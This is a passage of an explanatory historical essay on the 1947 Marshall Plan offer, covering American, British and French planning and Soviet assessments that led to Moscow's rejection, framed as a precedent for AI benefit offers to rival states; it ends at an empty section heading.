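# The Soviet rejection of the Marshall Plan in 1947, and what it implies for offering AI benefits to rivals

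## Europe in 1947 and the offer Marshall made

The Marshall Plan was the programme of American aid that helped pay for Western Europe's recovery after the Second World War. On 5 June 1947 the American Secretary of State, George C. Marshall, said in a speech at Harvard University that the United States would help if the Europeans drew up a recovery programme together. The offer was open to every European country, including the Soviet Union. Three weeks later the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, went to Paris to discuss the idea with Britain and France, but he walked out on 2 July. By 10 July Moscow had also kept out its Eastern European allies, including Poland and Czechoslovakia, which had already accepted. In September nine European communist parties founded the Communist Information Bureau, or Cominform, partly to organise opposition to the plan.

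Marshall made a universal offer, meaning one open to every state in its class, including the Soviet Union, the main rival of the United States. In an AI benefit offer, a leading AI state or company proposes to give others model access, revenue, safety technology or a share in governance. Such an offer can also be universal, and the Soviet response in 1947 is then a precedent worth studying in detail.

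An offer is designed to be refused if its makers choose the terms to make a particular recipient decline. It is not enough that they expect a refusal, or even hope for one. Historians interpret the episode differently depending on their school. Orthodox historians blame the Cold War mainly on Soviet expansion, revisionists stress American economic aims, and post-revisionists try to combine the two.

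### Food, coal and dollars

Western Europe did not grow enough food to feed itself even before the war. Britain grew about 32 percent of the food it ate, Belgium and Norway 47 percent, and among the sixteen countries that later joined the plan only Denmark was a net exporter of food. These figures come from the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *The European Recovery Program* (1947), a volume of background papers that congressional staff compiled that autumn. The region paid for imported food and raw materials by exporting manufactures, and covered the rest with income from shipping, insurance, foreign investments and tourists. The war had damaged all of these sources of income and removed two old trading partners. Germany, once the chief market and supplier for its western neighbours, was under occupation. The farm countries of eastern Europe had less to sell, and western factories could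 no longer supply the goods that eastern buyers wanted in return.

Europe had to turn to the United States for supplies. In 1947 American exports to Europe were on course to reach three times their prewar level. They included some 40 million tons of coal, which Europe had never before had to import from another continent. American sellers wanted dollars, which Europeans had few ways to earn. An extremely cold winter and then a summer drought made this dollar shortage worse, and the United Nations relief agency, which had been sending emergency supplies since the war, closed on 30 June.

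William Clayton, the American under secretary of state for economic affairs, estimated Europe's payments deficit at more than $5 billion and warned Marshall that millions of people in cities were slowly starving. How close the region was to collapse is still debatable. A retrospective on the plan in The American Interest cites the journalist James Surowiecki's point that Western Europeans had already rebuilt most of their railways, power grids and water systems by the spring of 1948, before the aid arrived. The two accounts are partly compatible, since a country can have working railways but no dollars to buy grain.

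Officials in Washington worried most about the political effects of hunger. Large communist parties competed for power in France and Italy, and that spring both countries' governments had pushed the communists out of their coalitions. On 12 March President Truman had asked Congress for economic and military aid to Greece and Turkey, and promised support for "free peoples who are resisting attempted subjugation by armed minorities or by outside pressures". Many historians date the Cold War from this policy, which became known as the Truman Doctrine. The Soviet reaction was milder than one might expect. *New Evidence on the Soviet Rejection of the Marshall Plan, 1947* (Parrish and Narinsky, 1994), which draws on newly opened Russian archives, reports that the Soviet consul in New York assured Moscow that 70 to 80 percent of Americans opposed granting aid on the grounds Truman had given. Soviet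 leaders kept talking about cooperation for weeks afterwards.

### Germany and the Moscow meeting

Truman made that speech two days into the Council of Foreign Ministers' conference in Moscow, which ran from 10 March to 24 April and was supposed to settle the future of Germany. American, British, French and Soviet forces each held a zone of the country, and without a common economic policy across the zones, German coal and industry could do little for the rest of Europe. The Marshall Foundation's *The Negotiations in Moscow will be Extremely Difficult* (2023) counts 43 recorded meetings at the conference. Marshall and Molotov sat at a round table with Ernest Bevin, the British Foreign Secretary, and Georges Bidault, the French foreign minister.

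The main economic dispute was over reparations, the payments in goods and equipment that the Soviet Union claimed from Germany for war damage. Mason (1947) traces the dispute in *Reflections on the Moscow Conference*, but he had advised Marshall at the conference and argues the American case. At the Yalta conference in early 1945, President Roosevelt accepted a Soviet figure of $20 billion, half of it for the Soviet Union, as a basis for study. The British refused to do even that. On Mason's account, the allies rejected the claim at Potsdam that summer and settled for removals of factory equipment, which would leave Germany just enough industry for a minimum standard of living. Export earnings would go first to pay for German imports. Germany would then have no surplus to hand over, so the Potsdam agreement implicitly excluded reparations from current production.

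In Moscow the Soviet delegation held that Yalta had fixed the $20 billion in reparations and that Potsdam had confirmed it. It made payment an absolute condition of any other agreement on Germany. The Americans then offered a limited concession. They wanted German industry to produce more than the occupiers had so far allowed, which would leave fewer factories to dismantle, and they proposed to compensate the recipients with goods from current output. But these deliveries could begin only after Germany had become an economic and political unit, and they could not raise the cost of the occupation. The only response was an approving remark by a Soviet official at a press conference.

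The Soviet Union had lost much of its industry in the war, and Parrish and Narinsky write that it saw reparations as a major source of capital for rebuilding. Any programme for European recovery would have to draw on the same German coal and factories from which the Soviets hoped to collect reparations. The failure in Moscow therefore left this conflict of interest unresolved before Marshall made his offer.

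Marshall called on Joseph Stalin, the Soviet leader, on 15 April and told him how much the deadlock worried him. Stalin replied that these were "only the first skirmishes and brushes of reconnaissance forces", and that people who had exhausted themselves in dispute usually came to see the need for compromise. Marshall concluded that Stalin was stalling until Western Europe collapsed. Parrish and Narinsky doubt this. In March Stalin had asked Bevin whether Britain's coal crisis was serious or merely noise in the press, an unlikely question if he was counting on a collapse. He may simply have been holding out for a better deal on Germany. Mason saw some truth in both kinds of explanation. The treaties with Germany's smaller wartime allies had taken some fifteen months of seemingly hopeless argument, so one deadlocked session proved little. But the two sides might no longer have enough in common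 to negotiate at all, and he thought events in Paris that summer strengthened this second view.

Marshall acted on the more pessimistic reading. In a radio address on 28 April, he said, "The patient is sinking while the doctors deliberate." He relayed Stalin's hopeful words but warned that Europe could not wait for "compromise through exhaustion", as the Oregon Daily Emerald's *Stalin Sees Possible Meeting On Issues Now Splitting Allies* (1947) reported the next day.

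### The speech at Harvard

Charles Bohlen, a Russia specialist who had interpreted for Marshall in Moscow, drafted the Harvard speech from memoranda by Clayton and by George F. Kennan, the head of the State Department's planning staff. Marshall gave it after lunch at an alumni meeting. According to the Marshall Foundation's *The Speech*, the State Department had held no talks with other governments beforehand and had not told the American press to expect anything important. Bevin learned of the speech from the radio. Bethell's *The Marshall Plan's sleeper start* recounts that a BBC correspondent had obtained an advance copy and recorded excerpts for broadcast in London that night, while the British embassy sent its summary by surface mail.

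Marshall spent most of the speech diagnosing Europe's economic problems. He argued that the ruined factories and railways mattered less than the breakdown of exchange between town and country. Farmers could find nothing to buy with their money, so they turned fields over to grazing and fed grain to their animals. Cities ran short of food, and governments spent their scarce foreign currency on importing it instead of on reconstruction. For the next three or four years, Europe would need far more from America than it could pay for. Marshall wanted aid to cure the underlying problem, and he said that piecemeal help as each crisis arose would not do so.

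Marshall's central condition was that the Europeans first agree among themselves on what they needed and what each country would contribute. They would draft a joint programme, a single European recovery plan based on pooled information about needs and resources, in place of separate national requests. The United States would give "friendly aid" in the drafting and later support the programme so far as was practical. Marshall wanted it "agreed to by a number, if not all European nations".

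Marshall's speech was ambiguous about the Soviet Union because he never named it, and a reader in Moscow could find both an invitation and a threat in the text. He described American policy as directed "not against any country or doctrine but against hunger, poverty, desperation and chaos", and promised full cooperation to any government willing to help with recovery. He also said that governments which manoeuvred to block the recovery of others could expect no help, and that parties which prolonged misery for political profit would meet American opposition. Molotov underlined that last warning in his copy.

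Marshall's offer left large gaps. He gave no sum, attached no detailed conditions, and did not say whether the money would come as gifts or loans. He also did not say where Europe ended or how many countries had to agree before a programme counted as joint. Congressional staff wrote later that year that the so-called Marshall Plan was "no plan at all", only a statement that the United States would look kindly on a sensible European request.

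Some of this vagueness was tactical. The same staff explained that Marshall did not want his proposal to look like "dictation from Washington". But he gave no sum because Washington had not worked one out. Truman appointed three committees on 22 June to study how much the country could afford, and none reported until October or November. When the Soviet delegation in Paris wanted to know the exact amount of aid, Congress had not voted any money and no American official could have given a firm answer.

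### From the speech to the Cominform

Several of the Soviet Union's Eastern European allies still had coalition governments that included non-communists, which mattered in July. Czechoslovakia's premier, Klement Gottwald, was a communist, but its foreign minister, Jan Masaryk, was not. Poland's president, Bolesław Bierut, was also a communist. In Moscow, Andrei Zhdanov, a member of the Soviet party's ruling Politburo, became the chief voice of the Cominform. Most of the dates below come from a chronology that the staff of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee compiled in 1947.

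| Date (1947) | Event |
|---|---|
| 5 June | Marshall speaks at Harvard. |
| 13–14 June | Bevin publicly welcomes the proposal; Bidault invites him to Paris. |
| 15 June | *Pravda*, the Soviet party newspaper, calls the proposal a plan for "political pressure with dollars". |
| 17–19 June | Bevin and Bidault confer in Paris, then invite Molotov to join them. Bevin tells Parliament that Britain will go ahead with or without the Soviet Union. |
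| 22–23 June | Molotov tells Soviet embassies in Warsaw, Prague and Belgrade to encourage those governments to take part, then accepts his own invitation. |
| 27 June | The three-power talks between Bevin, Bidault and Molotov open in Paris. |
| 2 July | The talks end without agreement. |
| 3 July | Britain and France invite 22 other European states to a wider conference. |
| 5 July | Ten governments have accepted, Poland's and Czechoslovakia's among them. |
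| 9 July | Poland, Romania, Bulgaria and Yugoslavia refuse. Gottwald flies to Moscow. |
| 10 July | Czechoslovakia withdraws its acceptance. Hungary, Albania and Finland refuse. |
| 12 July | The July conference opens in Paris with sixteen countries. |
| July–August | The Soviet Union signs trade and credit agreements with its allies, which observers call the "Molotov Plan". |
| 12 September | The sixteen accept six American conditions, among them lower trade barriers and a permanent joint organisation. |
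| 22 September | The sixteen send Washington their report on Europe's needs. |
| Late September | Nine communist parties found the Cominform at a meeting in Poland. *Pravda* announces it on 6 October. |

The sixteen countries were Britain, Ireland, France, Belgium, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden, Denmark, Iceland, Switzerland, Austria, Portugal, Italy, Greece and Turkey. They asked for about $19 billion. Truman requested $17 billion from Congress in December, and in the spring of 1948 Congress authorised $5.3 billion for the first twelve months. Over the whole programme, the United States provided about $13.3 billion, according to The American Interest, with $11.8 billion in grants and the rest in loans.

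## What Washington, London and Paris planned before the talks

American officials argued through May 1947 about whether a European recovery plan should include the Soviet Union and its Eastern European allies. British and French ministers faced the same question in the two weeks after Marshall's speech. Many papers that these officials and ministers wrote at the time are now public, and they are a safer guide to what anyone intended before the speech than the interviews Marshall and Kennan gave about the planning in 1952 and 1953. By then both men knew how Moscow had answered, and their accounts conflict.

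### The planning staff's first proposals

In early May that year, the State Department still described American aid as meant for friendly countries. Dean Acheson, Marshall's deputy, said publicly that the United States could not meet every request for help. According to The Spectator's *Selective Aid*, he promised first preference to "free peoples who are seeking to preserve their independence and democratic institutions". The article raised the possibility that Washington would turn this preference into a crude anti-Russian rule.

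According to The Foreign Service Journal (2004), Marshall returned from Moscow on 28 April and the next day told Kennan to set up a new unit, the Policy Planning Staff. On 15 May the staff agreed that the most crucial problem was in Western Europe, and named France, Italy, Britain and the occupied zones of Germany and Austria as the urgent cases. They judged the problem to be political and economic, not military.

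*Memorandum by the Director of the Policy Planning Staff (Kennan)* lists seven tentative principles for an aid programme, which Kennan discussed with Acheson on 19 May. Most of them concerned Western Europe alone. The western countries would work out a scheme for economic collaboration, ideally on the initiative of one of them. The United States would support it for four or five years, until the region no longer needed charity. Washington would agree its part with the British in advance, and Kennan hoped the programme would encourage some form of political association among the western states.

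Two of the principles dealt with communists. European governments would have to give guarantees against "communist sabotage or misuse" of the aid, and the United States had to be able to cut it off at once if the guarantees failed. Washington should also make sure the programme "leaves the road open for Czechoslovakia and other states within the Russian orbit". Those states could join as soon as they guaranteed to play a constructive part. Kennan was therefore planning a western programme that eastern countries might join later. He did not mention the Soviet Union as a possible member.

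To raise morale, he also proposed an immediate campaign, perhaps called "Coal for Europe", to increase coal output between July and December. Americans might observe breadless days and send the food they saved to mining areas. The aim was to convince Europeans that the United States had stopped talking and begun to act.

### The paper of 23 May and Clayton's memorandum

According to the Marshall Foundation, Kennan sent Acheson the staff's first formal recommendations on aid to Western Europe on 23 May. The staff advised aiming the aid at restoring Europe's economic health rather than at fighting communism as such. They also said that Europe had to take the initiative, with several countries making a joint request.

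American planners also considered launching the plan in the Economic Commission for Europe, a new United Nations body in which the Soviet Union had a seat. A proposal there would probably have to cover the whole continent. If it did, the staff wanted it framed so that Moscow's allies would either exclude themselves by rejecting the conditions or stop orienting their economies exclusively towards the Soviet Union. The planners had put this in writing thirteen days before the Harvard speech.

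A few days later, Clayton sent Acheson his warning about Europe's hungry cities, predicting that "there will be revolution" if living standards did not improve. The record of a meeting on 28 May includes his views on the eastern countries.

### The meeting of 28 May

The heads of the State Department's offices met that day, and Ward Allen, an official, wrote up the discussion in *Summary of Discussion on Problems of Relief, Rehabilitation and Reconstruction of Europe* (1947). Clayton opened by saying that Europe was buying 30 million tons of American coal at $20 a ton and 12 million tons of bread grain at over $100 a ton, for a total of at least $1.8 billion. He wanted the United States to spend $6 billion to $7 billion a year for three years. If it did nothing, he expected Europe to begin disintegrating in early 1948 and American exports to fall far enough to cause a depression at home.

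The officials then discussed whether to include Soviet-dominated Eastern Europe. Clayton argued that the West could do without Eastern Europe, but not the reverse. Western countries needed eastern coal and grain, but he expected the supplies to keep coming because the eastern countries had to earn foreign currency to pay for essential western goods. He thought the Soviet Union could not counteract this need for western trade and could dominate the region completely only by military force.

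Those at the meeting concluded that a European economic federation could work without the eastern countries. They generally agreed, however, to draw up the plan so that these countries could take part, "provided the countries would abandon near-exclusive Soviet orientation of their economies". Kennan's staff had described a similar choice five days earlier. The condition was demanding for governments that depended on Moscow, and it also threatened Moscow itself.

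Allen recorded no discussion of whether the Soviet Union should join. The country came up mainly as one likely to obstruct. Clayton considered the Economic Commission for Europe "completely unusable as a forum", because small countries were so afraid of the Soviet Union that Moscow could block anything constructive. He proposed preliminary talks with leaders in Britain, France and Italy, and with Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg.

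Dean Rusk, another State Department official, objected that public opinion might wreck the whole programme if Washington bypassed the United Nations again without first showing that the commission could not do the job. Someone suggested starting in the commission and withdrawing if progress stopped, but Bohlen pointed out that withdrawing would be hard. The choice of forum mattered for Soviet participation because Moscow already had a seat in the commission, whereas in any other setting someone would have to invite it.

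The British and French had similar doubts about the commission. *Relief of Europe*, a late June newspaper report on Papers Past, described officials in both countries as undecided about using it but inclined to think that small special committees could work more efficiently and more privately.

### Why Washington demanded a joint programme

Kennan told the meeting of 28 May that Europeans had to accept responsibility for the plan as its authors. Otherwise, he said, "powerful elements" would put the whole burden on the United States and then blame it for every failure. Two of his colleagues, Benjamin Cohen and Willard Thorp, wanted the United States to take more of the lead. They said that European nations had shown they could not agree on such matters, and might produce an unsound plan even if they did.

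Bohlen suggested a compromise between these positions. The United States would press the Europeans to do the planning and tell them that it could make aid politically acceptable at home only if they were developing an overall plan for economic cooperation. Marshall took much the same approach in his Harvard speech.

Congress had voted a large loan to Britain in 1946 and aid to Greece and Turkey in the spring of 1947, and it would have been hard to persuade it to fund another series of requests from individual governments. Acheson thought it impossible to prepare a programme and get it through Congress by 1 July. He suggested spending four to six months on work within the government, talks with other governments and public education. The administration could then ask for the money in a special autumn session or in January 1948. Officials recognised that they would need to offer something new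 with a definite time limit, and a single European plan with an end date met both requirements.

The planners also wanted a joint programme for economic reasons. Clayton believed that trade barriers were stifling European commerce and would lead each country to rebuild uneconomically behind them. Aid based on separate national requests would have financed that kind of rebuilding. Bohlen spoke of "perhaps an economic federation to be worked out over 3 or 4 years", and Kennan had already written of political association.

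Neither reason depended on the Soviet Union, and the demand for a joint programme would have made sense even if Moscow had been on good terms with Washington. For Belgium, integration meant lower barriers with existing trading partners, but for Poland or Romania it meant loosening economic ties to the Soviet Union, which the officials had made a condition of eastern membership.

### Bevin and Bidault in Paris, 17 to 19 June

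When Bevin and Bidault met in Paris to work out a response to Marshall, the American ambassador, Jefferson Caffery, followed their talks partly through British officials. On the afternoon of 18 June, Caffery (1947), in *The Ambassador in France (Caffery) to the Secretary of State*, reported that the two governments agreed on the need to invite the Soviet Union. They intended to word the invitation so that they would get an answer before 5 July, when a European economic committee was due to meet.

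The British told Caffery that Russian participation "would tend greatly to complicate things" and that a Russian refusal might be best. They added that the French seemed to share this feeling, but this is weak evidence of the French view. British officials were speaking for another government, and the key verb is garbled in the telegram, so the editors who published it guessed that it was "appear".

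Historians usually quote a second cable that Caffery sent that day, which also appears in the State Department's *The genesis of a European Recovery Program (June–September)*. In it, Caffery reported that Bevin and Bidault had separately told him they hoped the Soviets would refuse to cooperate. This is much better evidence than the first cable because the ministers were speaking for themselves.

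Yet the same British officials expected the programme to extend into Eastern Europe. They told Caffery that the two governments wanted to invite Belgium and the Netherlands once the talks had taken shape, and Czechoslovakia and Yugoslavia later. They did not assume that a Soviet refusal would keep Moscow's allies out.

On 19 June Caffery cabled that the British had "a firm verbal commitment" from the French to continue even if the Soviets turned down the invitation. The British showed him a tentative agenda that ranked the forms of American aid by importance, with raw materials, food and animal feed first, equipment second and financial credits last.

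The two ministers had hoped for a Soviet refusal, but it did not come at this stage. Bevin told the House of Commons on 23 June that he had received the Soviet reply the night before and that Molotov was coming to Paris (Hansard, 1947).

### Clayton in London, 24 to 26 June

Before the three-power talks began, Clayton spent three days in London with Bevin and other British ministers. The Foreign Office drew up a note for Bevin to use in Paris. The note recorded a hope that the scheme would cover all of Europe. It also recorded that Washington would be satisfied to start with the western countries, so long as others could join if they wished.

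According to the State Department's *Summary of Third Meeting of Under Secretary Clayton and Ambassador* (1947), Bevin asked Clayton on 26 June whether this note represented the American administration's approach. Clayton thought it did, but said Washington had not discussed everything in it. He described the attention the subject had received so far as "meager indeed", with practically all of it coming from the State Department. He could say only what he thought the administration would recommend to Congress. The western nucleus was therefore an understanding between Clayton and British ministers that Congress had not voted on.

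Bevin then said he expected the Soviet Union to demand priority for its own credits and push the other applicants aside. Clayton could give no categorical answer, but he thought the Soviet position on European recovery and related matters would have to change radically before the American people would approve financial help for Russia.

Clayton also explained why the Soviet Union would have trouble qualifying for emergency aid. The British and Americans had divided the programme into an emergency phase and a long-term phase. In the emergency phase the United States would supply food, fuel and fibre, which Clayton said were needed less farther east. The Soviet Union had delivered about 180,000 tons of wheat to France and was sending cotton to the Balkans. It took some 5 million tons of Polish coal a year as reparations, at very low prices, and it held gold.

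Clayton accepted that the Soviet Union might well need long-term credits for equipment and reconstruction. But in that phase borrowers were to go to the International Bank, now known as the World Bank. Hugh Dalton, the British finance minister, pointed out that the Soviet Union did not belong to the bank and so could not borrow from it. It could join, but a Treasury official thought this unlikely because members had to reveal their gold holdings.

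These remarks left very little for Moscow. It was formally eligible, but it did not need what the first phase would supply and could not draw on the second without joining an institution it had stayed out of. Nobody in the minutes proposed dividing the aid this way to keep the Soviets out, and there was a separate reason to do it, since Congress was more likely to fund hunger relief than steel mills. Still, Bevin said that if Russia did not get into the short-term scheme, it would not take part in the programme. He asked whether the United States would then support Britain in going ahead with the others, and Clayton said yes.

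By the time Bevin went to Paris, France had promised to carry on without Moscow, and the United States had promised to back him if he did the same. Soviet intelligence soon obtained an account of Clayton's London talks.

He still expected at least one of Moscow's allies to take part. He wanted a small committee of perhaps five countries to do the detailed work, and he mentioned France, Czechoslovakia and Italy as members. It would have proposals ready by early August for use in Washington in September. He also said that a member of Parliament had asked him to make sure aid did not stimulate the industrial West while neglecting the agrarian East.

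### What Kennan and Marshall remembered

The best-known account of why Marshall made his offer to all of Europe comes from an interview Kennan gave on 19 February 1953. In the notes, published as the Marshall Foundation's *Interview with George F. Kennan* (1953), he described a meeting in Marshall's office with Bohlen, Cohen, Clayton and probably Acheson. Marshall asked each man for his views, then asked whether it was safe to address the offer to the whole continent and what would happen if Russia decided to come in.

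Kennan replied that the proposal did not specify which countries would give and which would receive. If the Soviets accepted, he said, the United States should welcome them, point out that they produced raw materials and food that Western Europe badly needed, and discuss with them what each country could contribute. Clayton also spoke in London about Soviet wheat and cotton, so at least one other official was thinking of the Soviet Union as a supplier at the time.

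Writers often sum up Kennan's advice as "play it straight", a phrase generally credited to his 1967 memoirs. It does not appear in the notes of the 1953 interview, where he described the offer in tougher terms. He said a "price of Russian participation" would have been cooperation in removing barriers to trade between East and West, which would have reversed Soviet policy. "In a sense, we put Russia over the barrel," he said, because it had to either decline or accept an arrangement that meant the end of the Iron Curtain.

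The record of 28 May partly supports Kennan's account. His colleagues agreed to require a change in trade policy from the Eastern European countries, but Allen noted no terms for the Soviet Union itself. Allen also recorded no remark by Marshall, so Kennan may have been remembering a different meeting. The image of a trap with two exits may partly reflect hindsight, since Kennan was speaking almost six years after Moscow rejected the plan.

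Marshall remembered Kennan's role differently. He told Roy Foulke and Harry Price, who was writing a history of the plan, that Kennan and others had opposed including the Soviet Union and its satellites, according to their notes (Price and Foulke, 1952, *Interview IV*). He said they had also disliked the sentence that directed American policy against hunger and poverty rather than against any group, but that he had insisted on both.

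The papers of May 1947 make this hard to accept as it stands. Kennan's staff had advised against making the aid an anti-communist measure and had considered a proposal to the whole continent. Kennan may still have objected to particular wording while Marshall was finishing the speech. He had favoured a western programme with room for eastern countries, which is narrower than an open invitation. Foulke's notes are also a summary of a conversation held five years after the events, and at one point he added that his own recollection differed from Marshall's.

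*The Plan the East Rejected*, a later popular account in American Heritage, makes Kennan and Bohlen sound more confident than either man did. In it, they tell Marshall not to worry, because the plan would require a full view of each country's industry and the secretive Stalin would never agree. The article quotes Bohlen on the propaganda value of a Soviet refusal but gives no source. Neither Allen's summary nor Kennan's interview contains the argument about secrecy.

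### Why the offer went to all of Europe

Marshall gave his own reason to Price and Foulke (1953) in a second interview, *Interview V*. He said many Europeans in 1947 were "very timid about opposing the Soviet Union", and he feared that excluding the Soviets from the start would scare them and perhaps keep some countries away. No paper from May 1947 gives this as the reason for the decision, but Clayton had spoken on 28 May of the small countries' "paralyzing fear" of Moscow.

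The danger was particularly clear in France and Italy, which had large communist parties. If either government had joined a programme that excluded the Soviet Union, the communists could have accused it of splitting Europe for American money. An open invitation made that charge much harder to sustain, because any split would then result from a Soviet refusal. It also let Bidault show French voters that he had sought Soviet participation.

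Marshall had shown the same concern about blame that spring in Moscow. He told Price and Foulke that officials had considered launching the plan as soon as the foreign ministers' conference ended. He vetoed the idea because he did not want it to look as if the western allies had come to Moscow already agreed to go ahead without the Soviets.

The open offer was risky at home because Congress was unlikely to vote billions for a programme that included the Soviet Union, as Clayton's answer to Bevin implied. Marshall most feared a hostile reaction in the Midwest, and he kept the plan secret so that he could "spring the plan with explosive force" before opponents had time to organise. He did not consult Arthur Vandenberg, the Republican who chaired the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, before the speech. Vandenberg later advised him to argue for the money on anti-communist grounds, but Marshall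 wanted to keep the case more constructive.

The size of this risk depends on how likely the Soviets were to accept. Kennan later described the offer as one Moscow could hardly have accepted. But Marshall told Price and Foulke he thought the Soviet Union and its allies "came close to associating themselves" with the programme, and changed their minds only after the consultations in Paris.

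## How Moscow read the offer in June 1947

Marshall could only guess how close the Soviet Union had come to joining the plan. Since the early 1990s, historians have been able to check his guess against some of the Soviet government's own papers. In separate reports published together in 1994, the American political scientist Scott Parrish and the Russian historian Mikhail Narinsky both found that Moscow took the offer seriously in June, although Soviet officials distrusted it from the first week.

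### First impressions

The Soviet ambassador in Washington, Nikolai Novikov, cabled his assessment on 9 June, four days after the speech, relying mainly on American newspapers. He reported that Marshall had spoken in vague generalities, but that the initiative seemed to support the Monnet Plan, a French scheme for rapid industrial growth that relied on German coal. Novikov thought Marshall wanted to prompt the British to join France in drawing up a European recovery plan. He already saw signs of "a Western European bloc directed against us". He also reported that the State Department was working furiously on the plan, though Clayton's remarks in London suggest it was doing less than Novikov believed.

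Novikov already held this view of American policy. In an earlier dispatch, known as the Novikov Note, he described American exports of goods and capital to weakened countries as a stage "on the road to world domination" (Nuremberg Media, *Novikov Note Received From the Soviet Embassy in the USA*, 2021). He would probably have seen a hostile bloc in almost any American aid programme, so his first cable is better evidence of the embassy's assumptions than of anything new in Marshall's speech.

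Molotov read the speech in Russian translation and underlined it heavily. He marked the warning to parties that profited from misery, the passages on how serious Europe's condition was, and Marshall's remark that everyone could see what this might do to the American economy. He also noted that the Europeans would agree on their needs and take the initiative, and that the United States would only help and support them.

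Parrish infers that Molotov saw American self-interest behind the offer but also a chance to turn it to Soviet advantage, perhaps by obtaining credits for reconstruction. If the Europeans were going to write the programme themselves, the Soviet Union could help write it. Parrish admits the inference is tenuous. The underlining shows which sentences caught Molotov's attention, but not what he concluded from them.

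Molotov's deputy, Yakov Malik, met the British ambassador on 10 June and the French chargé d'affaires the next day, and asked both how much aid the Americans might give and on what conditions. Neither told him anything beyond what was in the speech. They had no figure to give, but a suspicious government could easily have thought they were hiding something.

### Accepting the invitation

*Pravda* attacked Marshall's proposal on 15 June, but the Soviet leadership had not yet decided how to respond. Six days later the Politburo approved a favourable reply to the British and French invitation. A draft survives as the Soviet government's *Note handed by Comrade Avalov to Mr Bidault* (1947). In the draft, the government agreed that Europe's main task was to restore its economies quickly, and that American help would make this easier because American production had grown during the war. It said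 it did not know what kind of aid the United States might offer or on what conditions, and proposed meeting on 27 June.

"Avalov" was the cover name of Ivan Agayants, who ran Soviet intelligence in Paris. The document's editors say he had acquired secret papers on the Marshall Plan by the time the Soviet delegation arrived.

On 22 June Molotov (1947), in *Telegram from V.M. Molotov to Soviet embassies in Warsaw, Prague and Belgrade*, told his diplomats to deliver a message in person to Bierut, Gottwald and the Yugoslav leader, Josip Broz Tito. The message said that Moscow thought it desirable for friendly allied countries to take the initiative and announce that they wanted to take part in the programme, as Belgium and the Netherlands had already done. Poland replied enthusiastically within two days, and Czechoslovakia did so on 1 July.

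This cable is the best evidence from June that the Soviet leaders thought they might take part. In it, Molotov asked three governments to commit themselves in public, which he would have had little reason to do if Moscow had already decided to refuse, since he would then have had to tell them to withdraw. The assessments by Novikov and other officials are weaker evidence because their superiors could ignore them.

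Molotov also told the three embassies which countries he would support in Paris. He would insist on a role for Poland, Yugoslavia, Czechoslovakia, Norway, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg, because Germany had occupied them and they had helped to defeat it. He would object to Germany's former satellites, among which he counted Austria, and to the former neutrals. He was making wartime suffering and service the test of who deserved American aid, a test that few countries could have passed more easily than the Soviet Union. It would have excluded Italy, Sweden and Switzerland, but also Hungary, Romania and Bulgaria, where Soviet influence was strong, so Molotov was not simply trying to bring in as many friendly governments as he could.

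In 1979, Molotov told the writer Felix Chuyev that the foreign ministry had at first wanted all the socialist countries to take part. His cable supports his memory of early interest, but in June 1947 he was planning to include only some of those countries.

### Varga's forecast of an American slump

In early June Molotov asked Yevgeny Varga, an influential Soviet economist, to explain why the Americans had made the offer. In his report, dated 24 June, Varga argued that the United States was heading for an economic crisis in which production would fall by 20 percent and ten million people would lose their jobs. The crisis would also shake American banks and damage the country's prestige abroad.

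Varga reasoned that the United States had to export more to soften the crisis. Europe could not pay for more American goods, so the Americans would have to sell them on credit, even to borrowers who would never repay. If they had to give away several billion dollars' worth of goods in their own interest, they would try to get the greatest possible political benefit in return.

Varga saw five such benefits in Marshall's demand for a joint programme:

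- The United States would show its superiority, because all of Europe would have to apply to it together.
- It could demand the economic unification of Germany on capitalist lines and unite Western Europe against the Soviet Union on the German question.
- It could make the removal of the "iron curtain" a condition of reconstruction.
- If the Soviet Union refused to take part, the Americans could press the other countries to form an anti-Soviet bloc.
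- If the plan failed, they could blame the Soviet Union.

Some of this was close to American officials' thinking. Clayton also feared that falling exports would cause a depression, and Kennan later described freer trade with the East as the condition for Soviet participation. But Varga missed the simplest reason for a joint programme, which was that Congress was impatient with separate national requests.

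Varga did not say whether the Soviet Union should take part. Parrish thinks Varga's argument pointed towards bargaining, because a country that had to lend might also lend to the Soviet Union without onerous conditions. But even if the United States had to export to avoid a slump, it did not have to export to the Soviet Union. Western Europe alone could absorb enormous quantities of American goods, and Clayton was planning on that basis.

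It is also hard to tell how much of the report Varga believed. In a 1946 book, he had suggested that capitalist governments might learn to plan their economies well enough to avoid another Great Depression. Colleagues were already attacking him for this, and later in 1947 the Soviet press denounced him and he had to recant. He may have predicted an American crash and listed hostile American motives to protect himself. Parrish suggests that Varga may have been more hopeful about cooperation with the West than he let on.

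### Novikov's second cable

Novikov sent Moscow a new assessment on 24 June, much darker than his first. He wrote that the Truman Doctrine had failed politically because it was too crude. Many Americans disliked it, and Western Europeans did not want to be caught in a quarrel between the two powers. Marshall, he wrote, had found a subtler way to pursue the same goals of stopping the "democratisation" of Europe (the Soviet term for the advance of communist-led governments), encouraging the Soviet Union's opponents and strengthening American capital in Europe and Asia.

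He did not believe that the Europeans would really take the initiative. He thought American representatives would tell them what to propose, and he assumed that Clayton was in London for that purpose. Four days later, the Soviet news agency TASS's *Telegram from the correspondent of TASU in London* (1947) relayed to Moscow an Associated Press reporter's account of the London talks. According to the reporter, the two governments wanted Germany at the centre of the plan and would resist Soviet claims to reparations from current production.

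Novikov also thought the invitation to Moscow was a formality. In his view, the western governments did not expect the Soviet Union to join, and had invited it because openly excluding it would have hurt them too much politically. Bevin and Bidault had privately told the American ambassador in Paris much the same thing six days earlier.

Yet Novikov advised Moscow to attend, for several reasons. The delegation could find out how much aid was on offer and on what terms. It could seek "a decisive role" in writing the programme and press for preference for the allied countries that had suffered most in the war. By taking part, the Soviet Union could make it harder for Washington to build a hostile bloc. And because any recovery plan would draw on German resources, the talks would give Moscow another chance to raise the issue of reparations.

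In his cable, Novikov agreed with Varga that economic pressures lay behind the offer, but he warned that Truman faced strong opposition to spending large sums on Europe and that Congress might not approve the money. This undercut part of Varga's report, because if Novikov was right, the Soviet Union could not count on the United States having to lend.

Novikov had good reason to be careful. Many Soviet diplomats had died in the purges of the 1930s, and Parrish suggests Novikov may have exaggerated his pessimism so that nobody could accuse him of lacking vigilance. According to Nuremberg Media, the authorities removed him as ambassador that October for betraying the trust of the party's Central Committee.

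By 24 June the Soviet government had already accepted the invitation, and Bevin had announced this in Parliament the day before. Novikov's advice to attend therefore matched what his superiors had already decided. Had they still been undecided, his advice might have deserved extra weight, since a frightened official would have found it safer to advise against attending.

### The delegation's instructions

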